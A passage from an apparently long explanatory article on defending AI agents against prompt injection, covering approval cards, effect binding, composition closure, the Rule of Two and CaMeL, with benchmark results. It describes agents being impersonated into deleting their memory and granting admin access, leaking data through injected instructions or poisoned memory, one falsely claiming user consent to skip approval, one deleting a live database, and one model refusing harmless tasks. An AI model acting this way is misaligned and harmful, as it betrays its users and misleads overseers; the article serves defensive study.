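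One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

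In another case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup. Before this destructive step, it asked the researcher for confirmation twice, and the researcher said yes both times. The owner had to reinstall the email software, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

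A third researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly suspected a trick. To check, they messaged the owner's Discord account to ask whether it was still him, and took the reply "yes" as proof, although an impostor in control of that account would also have said yes.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples, so these cases don't show how often agents make such mistakes. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents also had unusually free access to their machines. But the confirmation before the email reset shows that an approval step gives no protection if the person requesting the action can also approve it. The same is true when a browser agent presses the approval button itself, as Hossen's agents did.

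### How effect binding and trusted rendering work

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) proposes a design that keeps the approval out of the agent's reach. In this design, effect binding extends dynamic linking from the amount and payee to every detail of an action, and trusted rendering means that software the agent can't influence writes the description the user sees. Others had already published much of the design, and the paper's main additions are its attacks and measurements.

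The design assumes that the agent is completely hostile. The agent may lie about what it is doing, change its request after the user approves it, reuse old approvals or send a flood of requests. The design also assumes that the user is honest but may be inattentive. It trusts the user's phone and a gateway, a separate server that every consequential request must pass through. It does not try to protect a user who knowingly approves a harmful action, or to stop leaks through files the agent is allowed to read.

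If Dana's agent tried to share the payroll, the approval would work as follows:

1. **Request.** The agent asks the gateway to share the file with `r.lang@outside.example`.
2. **Description.** The gateway puts the request into a standard form that lists the operation, the file, the recipient and every other detail. It then computes a checksum of the result.
3. **Decision to ask.** The gateway's policy can allow the request, refuse it or require approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
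4. **Card.** Dana opens the approval page on her phone. The page comes straight from the gateway, which writes the card from the stored description.
5. **Signature.** If she approves, her phone signs a message containing the checksum, the reference number and a value that works only once. It uses a passkey, a login credential whose private key stays out of the agent's reach.
6. **Execution.** When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored request. If the agent has changed any detail, the gateway refuses.

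The final step matters because released products have already executed something other than what their users approved, as Kodathala and colleagues note.

A simplified card for Dana might look like this:

```
SHARE   /payroll/2026-09
WITH    r.lang@outside.example

This is the first time you have shared with this address.
Requested by: invoice-agent

The agent's explanation (may be false):
"Sending the invoice summary to the accountant."
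```

Dana had asked only for a summary of her invoices, so the first two lines should give her enough reason to refuse. If the agent had written the whole card, she would have seen only its explanation and might well have approved.

The card works the same way whether the agent has gone rogue or has obeyed an instruction in an invoice. It also helps against a thief who has copied Dana's cookie, because the request appears on her phone when she isn't expecting one.

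An agent in Dana's browser would bypass the gateway, so the file service would have to issue the card itself. Because the service can't tell the agent's clicks from hers, it would also have to ask her to approve files she shares by hand. The card above identifies a file but not its contents, so if the agent can edit the file, the service should include a checksum of the contents in what Dana signs.

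### What the tests of the design found

Kodathala and colleagues did not test their design on people. They used simulated approvers, whose habits they had to assume, and 15 language models.

Effect binding gave the clearest results. Four kinds of attack changed or reused an approval after the user had given it. They succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, and never against the full design. The design should prevent these attacks by construction, and a formal proof supports this under three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted part of the card, only the real user can register a passkey, and the page that displays the card is honest. The last assumption is necessary because the phone's passkey hardware signs the message without displaying it. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, their proof software found an attack.

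Trusted rendering made a large difference when the agent lied, but the size depended on the approver:

| Approver | Attacks that got through when the agent wrote the card | Attacks that got through when the gateway wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user who compares the card with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Simulated user who believes the agent's explanation | 54% | 54%, or 5% with the explanation removed |
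| 15 language models, on a separate set of attacks | 70% | 2% |

In one of the attacks shown to the language models, the user had asked the agent to email a report to the boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description of it, but refused when they saw the gateway's card, which listed both recipients.

The more detailed card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text such as "report placeholder" in the messages to be sent. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%.

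Using a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer. The phone's main advantage is that it protects against tampering with that computer's screen, but the experiments did not test this.

Flooding attacks still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated user who sometimes misses details, even though the design limits how many requests an agent can make and locks it out after repeated refusals. These percentages depend on how often the researchers assumed such a user would make a mistake. The 3% figure is for a user who never misses a difference, so Kodathala and colleagues treat it as better than any person could achieve.

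### How carefully people read permission prompts

By default, Claude Code used to ask users for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%.

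An experiment in the same report gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people get used to clicking "approve".

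The testers had little to lose on projects that weren't their own, so developers protecting their own code might do better. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which could have made them more careful than usual. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes didn't change. But the testers were judging technical commands, and a card that names a file and a recipient might hold their attention better.

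Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users switched off approvals themselves, which the AgentForger attacker had to do for the victim.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan covers more work than a single prompt and is easier to relate to what the user wants, so people may read it more carefully. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a danger.

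Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that it had allowed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since its product is more useful when it can run longer without interruption. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

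A classifier may recognise danger better than a tired user, but it has no record of what Dana decides elsewhere. It might stop her agent from sharing the payroll with a new bookkeeper even if she had agreed to it by phone.

### Who decides which actions need approval

The usual way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask only about consequential or irreversible actions. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts of money and new payees. Under that last policy, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions the system allowed without asking. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, but the result shows that when a system asks less often, much of the risk comes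 from the choice of what to ask about instead of from the user's inattention.

The agent is poorly suited to make that choice. The agent at PocketOS guessed that the deletion would affect only a test system. In one of the simulated attacks, an agent avoided needing approval by falsely claiming that the user had asked for the action.

Dana has a better idea of what matters to her, but she may have to decide before she knows what cases will come up. The gateway lets a user tick "allow similar" to approve a limited group of later actions. For the simulated user who sometimes misses details, this option reduced the attack success rate from 20% to zero, because the system no longer treated a request with a new recipient as ordinary. For a user who often approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

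The file service can detect whether a deletion is permanent or a recipient is new, but it can't detect that a payroll file is more sensitive than a lunch menu unless someone has labeled it. Dana's company could label whole folders, though it would have to keep the labels up to date.

Payment law offers one way to divide this responsibility. The European Commission's regulation lets a provider skip the full check in specified cases, including payments to a payee on the customer's own trusted list and small payments within a running limit. The customer must pass the full check to add anyone to the list. A provider may also skip the check for payments it judges low risk, but only while its fraud rate stays at or below a set level. An auditor must review the provider's method and figures every year.

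Dana's file service could easily copy the trusted list. It would ask her about `r.lang@outside.example` but not about her accountant. But an agent could then send the accountant the payroll without asking her, even if she had wanted to share only a summary of the invoices. The fraud-rate rule would be harder to copy, because every payment has an amount and customers tend to complain when money disappears, whereas a file service may never find out that someone shared a file against its owner's wishes.

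A service can also show fewer approval prompts by making more actions reversible. If it keeps deleted invoices for 30 days, it may not need to ask Dana about each deletion, provided the agent can't permanently delete them itself. Sharing can't be fully reversed, because Dana can withdraw access to the payroll later but can't take back a copy that someone has already downloaded.

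## Limits on sequences of permitted actions

A leak can consist entirely of permitted actions. Suppose Dana gives her agent two jobs: checking the payroll total against the bank statement and answering suppliers' questions about their invoices. The first job requires permission to read the payroll, and the second requires permission to email people outside the company. If the agent emails the payroll to a supplier, it uses only those two permissions. A server that checks each request separately therefore allows both the file read and the email.

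A task-specific token would probably contain both permissions, because the work needs both. Dana could approve every email herself, but after twenty ordinary replies she might not notice the payroll in the next one. Catching the leak reliably requires a check that connects the email with what the agent did earlier.

### How composition closure works

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes composition closure, which forbids certain combinations of actions within one session. A gateway between the agent and its services enforces the rules. The model can't change the rules or the gateway's record of the session. The process has five steps:

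1. **Sorting tools.** The company assigns each tool to an action type, such as reading confidential data or sending something outside.
2. **Listing combinations.** It lists pairs of action types that may not occur in the same session, and longer sequences that may not occur in a particular order.
3. **Starting the session.** The gateway creates a signed record of the user's task, the agent's permissions and the forbidden combinations. The history of actions starts empty.
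4. **Checking an action.** Before each action, the gateway checks whether the agent has permission for it and whether it would complete a forbidden combination.
5. **Updating the history.** If the action passes, the gateway adds its type to the history and forwards the request.

Suppose Dana's company forbids combining "read confidential" with "send outside", and an email from a supplier contains an instruction to include the payroll in the reply.

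| Step | What the agent tries to do | Action type | Gateway's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the payroll | Read confidential | Allow |
| 2 | Message Dana the total | Send inside | Allow |
| 3 | Open the supplier's email | Read ordinary | Allow |
| 4 | Email the payroll to the supplier | Send outside | **Refuse**, because step 1 is in the history |

The gateway would also have blocked a harmless reply at step 4, because it compares action types, not the contents of the email. It blocks a forbidden pair in either order, so if the agent had answered the suppliers first, it couldn't have opened the payroll afterwards.

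An attacker may try a longer sequence, such as having the agent read the payroll, copy part of it into a new file and send that file to a colleague's account. Any two of these actions may be ordinary office work, so the company would forbid only the full sequence of three. The gateway would then refuse the last step even if the agent had done other things between the steps.

When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the parent's history of actions also restricts the sub-agent. If the parent has read the payroll, the sub-agent can't send outside email either. The sub-agent gets only the permissions that both its parent and its own role allow, and it inherits every forbidden combination of actions. What the parent has already used also counts toward the sub-agent's limits on totals, such as the number of irreversible actions. An attacker who takes over the sub-agent can therefore do no more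 than the parent could, but may be able to do just as much if the company hasn't narrowed the sub-agent's permissions.

### What Muruaga proves and measures

In the central proof, a leak requires two types of action, and the company has forbidden that pair. The gateway refuses whichever action comes second because the first is already in the history. The proof holds only if the list of forbidden combinations covers every outcome the company wants to prevent and doesn't change during the session. The gateway must also handle one request at a time. Otherwise, two sub-agents could both pass the check before either action reached the history.

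Muruaga tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks, and on InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attack cases. In the AgentDojo security test, the software inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step, so the results don't depend on whether the attack would have worked on the model.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
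|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, other unwanted changes, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

Composition closure was the main reason for the zeros. The reductions in destruction and unwanted changes came from another check, which compares each action with a task description that the user's side supplies before the session.

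The zero success rates are good evidence that the gateway enforces its list, but weaker evidence that a company could write a complete list. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the InjecAgent data thefts succeeded. The protection also depends on classifying tools correctly. On a third benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the test setup had classed tools named "DataExfiltrationTool" and "DataExportTool" as ordinary writing.

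The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approvals. Without approvals, the largest drop was in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%. All the tests were synthetic, and Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks that supplemented them.

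### A simpler limit on each session

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) avoids the need for a long list of combinations. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

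If a task requires an agent to read untrusted content, access sensitive data and send messages externally, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. Dana's session involves all three, because the agent reads suppliers' emails, opens the payroll and sends replies.

Dana could split the work into two sessions and keep the payroll out of the one that handles email. But that session would still need the invoices, which are also private. Another solution comes from Meta's example of an email assistant, which may read private and untrusted mail but send messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Dana's trusted recipients might be her regular suppliers, though the agent could still send one supplier's invoice to another.

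An agent's properties can also change during a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access and permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The attack then can't reach its final step, even if the agent read a malicious page earlier.

The rule is easy to apply while designing an agent, but Meta supports it with examples and not measurements.

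### How CaMeL tracks data

Composition closure blocks Dana's harmless reply because it records what kind of action the agent took, but not which data went into the email. CaMeL tracks the data. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published this design in 2025, building on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025) explains the steps in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*:

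1. **Planning.** A "privileged" model receives the user's request, but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. **Running the plan.** An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The interpreter is ordinary software, not a language model.
3. **Reading untrusted text.** When the program needs a fact from an email or a file, a "quarantined" model reads the text and returns a value, such as an address. This model can't use tools.
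4. **Labelling values.** The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. A value made from other values inherits their labels.
5. **Checking tool calls.** Before each call, a policy uses the labels to decide whether to allow it. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the system can ask the user.

A simplified plan for Dana's jobs might look like this:

```
payroll = read_file("/payroll/2026-09")
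total = quarantined_model("Find the total", payroll)
send_message("dana", total)

question = read_email("supplier")
invoice = read_file("/invoices/2026-09/supplier")
reply = quarantined_model("Answer this", question, invoice)
send_email("supplier", reply)
```

A malicious instruction in the supplier's email can change the wording of `reply`, but can't add a step that puts the payroll into the reply. The reply's labels list only the email and the invoice as sources, so a policy can allow the reply even though the agent opened the payroll earlier.

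Separating the models would not be enough without the labels. In one of Debenedetti and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can replace the address. The plan stays the same, but the document goes to the attacker. The labels record that the address came from the notes, so the policy can require the user to confirm it.

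CaMeL's policies still check one tool call at a time, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT*. Their extension checks the whole program before any tool runs and can enforce rules about order, such as requiring the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the checker reports that path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The checker is designed to overestimate what loops may do, so it can also reject safe plans.

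### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests in *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a competing defence, support the claim about security, since none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when no attack was present, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had adapted CaMeL's code to their own test setup, so these results may understate CaMeL's performance.

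In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested newer models and found a weakness when several CaMeL agents work together. In one experiment, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had kept untrusted data away from its own planning model, but the data became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

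The paper's solution, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table gives results from the paper's multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks completed: Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
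| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

The completion rates are for tasks without an attack. Fable 5 often declined harmless tasks in this benchmark, so its rates cover only the 45 of 97 tasks it did not refuse.

The stronger models lost less, but GPT-5.5 still completed about 21 percentage points fewer tasks. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If an invoice refers to a delivery note that Dana didn't mention, an ordinary agent can decide to open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allows for that.

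In the table, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but it may still benefit from the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than general resistance, and Hossen's notes did succeed against the same model.

Their tests also left out CaMeL's policies on where data may go. The tests measured whether an attacker could change the agent's steps, but not whether an attacker could change the data in a step the user wanted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the policies on halves CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

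Agents that operate a computer through its screen need much longer plans. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such agents averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The planner has to prepare for many possible screens without seeing any of them.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret by skipping a step. Suppose a variable starts as "true" and the program changes it to "false" only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable stays "true" and keeps its public label, although anyone who reads it can infer that the balance is high. CaMeL can also leak a secret bit by bit if it repeatedly retries a program that its policies have blocked. An attacker would first need a plan containing such code, which is difficult to get when the planner never reads the attacker's text.

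Garby and colleagues designed a programming language that closes these gaps, and checked the proofs with software. An agent built with the language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without policies.

### A task that needs the forbidden combination

Suppose Dana asks her agent to send the payroll to her accountant. The task requires the agent to read confidential data and send it outside.

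Muruaga's gateway can allow a forbidden pair for a session if the task description explicitly authorises both types of action. It has to do this before the session starts, so an injected instruction can't create the exception. But composition closure doesn't distinguish one outside recipient from another. If the agent opens a malicious invoice in the same session, it could also send the payroll to `r.lang@outside.example`, unless a separate check limits the recipients. On AgentDojo, 14 of the 18 attacks that got past the gateway overlapped with the user's task in a similar way.

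Under the Rule of Two, the agent may send the payroll unsupervised if it reads nothing untrustworthy in that session. If it also opens the suppliers' invoices, someone has to supervise it.

CaMeL handles this case most precisely, because the payroll's label can list the accountant as a permitted reader. The policy would then allow the email to her and block sending it to anyone else. But someone has to write and update that policy, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden on users. Asking Dana about every unlisted recipient would bring back approval fatigue.

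### Leaks across sessions and through memory

An agent could copy the payroll into an ordinary file on Monday and email that file to an outsider on Tuesday. Both sessions would pass Muruaga's check, because Tuesday's session starts with an empty history. Muruaga tested an attack that splits reading and sending between sessions, and the gateway allowed it, as expected from its design.

Keeping the history forever would stop this leak, but an agent that had once opened the payroll could never email a supplier again. A better solution would keep a confidential label on the copied file, so that opening it on Tuesday counted as reading confidential data. Every service that stored the file would have to preserve the label. Muruaga leaves tracking across sessions to future work.

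This also weakens the Rule of Two, which allows an agent to start afresh in a new session. Meta defines a new session by its fresh context window, which no longer contains the earlier text. Starting one removes a malicious email from the conversation, but not from a file the agent wrote after reading it.

An agent's memory can carry instructions forward in the same way. Suppose a supplier's email states that Dana wants payroll reports sent to a new address each month, and the agent saves this as one of her preferences. The next session may load it alongside her real preferences, with nothing to show that it came from the email. If the system treated memory as trusted, CaMeL's planning model would then be exposed to the attacker's text.

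Surapani and colleagues therefore include memory entries among the content whose origin a system should track. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an agent's earlier conversations may contain untrusted data and should not enter the context of a later request. Under this rule, Dana's agent would send remembered text to the quarantined model unless the system could show that the text came from her. The planner would lose some useful information, such as a preference the agent had correctly learned from a colleague's email. Peters-Gill and colleagues have not extended their guarantees to agents that share memory.

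### A single harmful action

Some attacks do harm with a single action that the agent has permission to take, so forbidding more pairs of actions would not stop them. In Muruaga's InjecAgent tests, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks succeeded this way.

The Rule of Two has the same limitation. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change live systems but reads only trusted data. It has two of the three properties, so it satisfies the rule. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was much like this one, since no attacker had influenced it. Meta states that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions.

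CaMeL can help if an attacker's text determines which file the agent will delete, because the file's name carries a label showing its source. It offers less protection if the planning model makes a bad decision. A plan to delete the wrong storage volume could contain only trusted values, and CaMeL would carry it out unless a policy restricted deletions.

Muruaga's gateway therefore has a separate check for high-impact actions. It scores each action by how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is. If the score is above a set threshold, the gateway requires a single-use approval for that exact action. The deletion at PocketOS would probably have crossed a sensible threshold if someone had rated the volume as live data, but Dana's mistaken deletion of one invoice might score too low to require approval.
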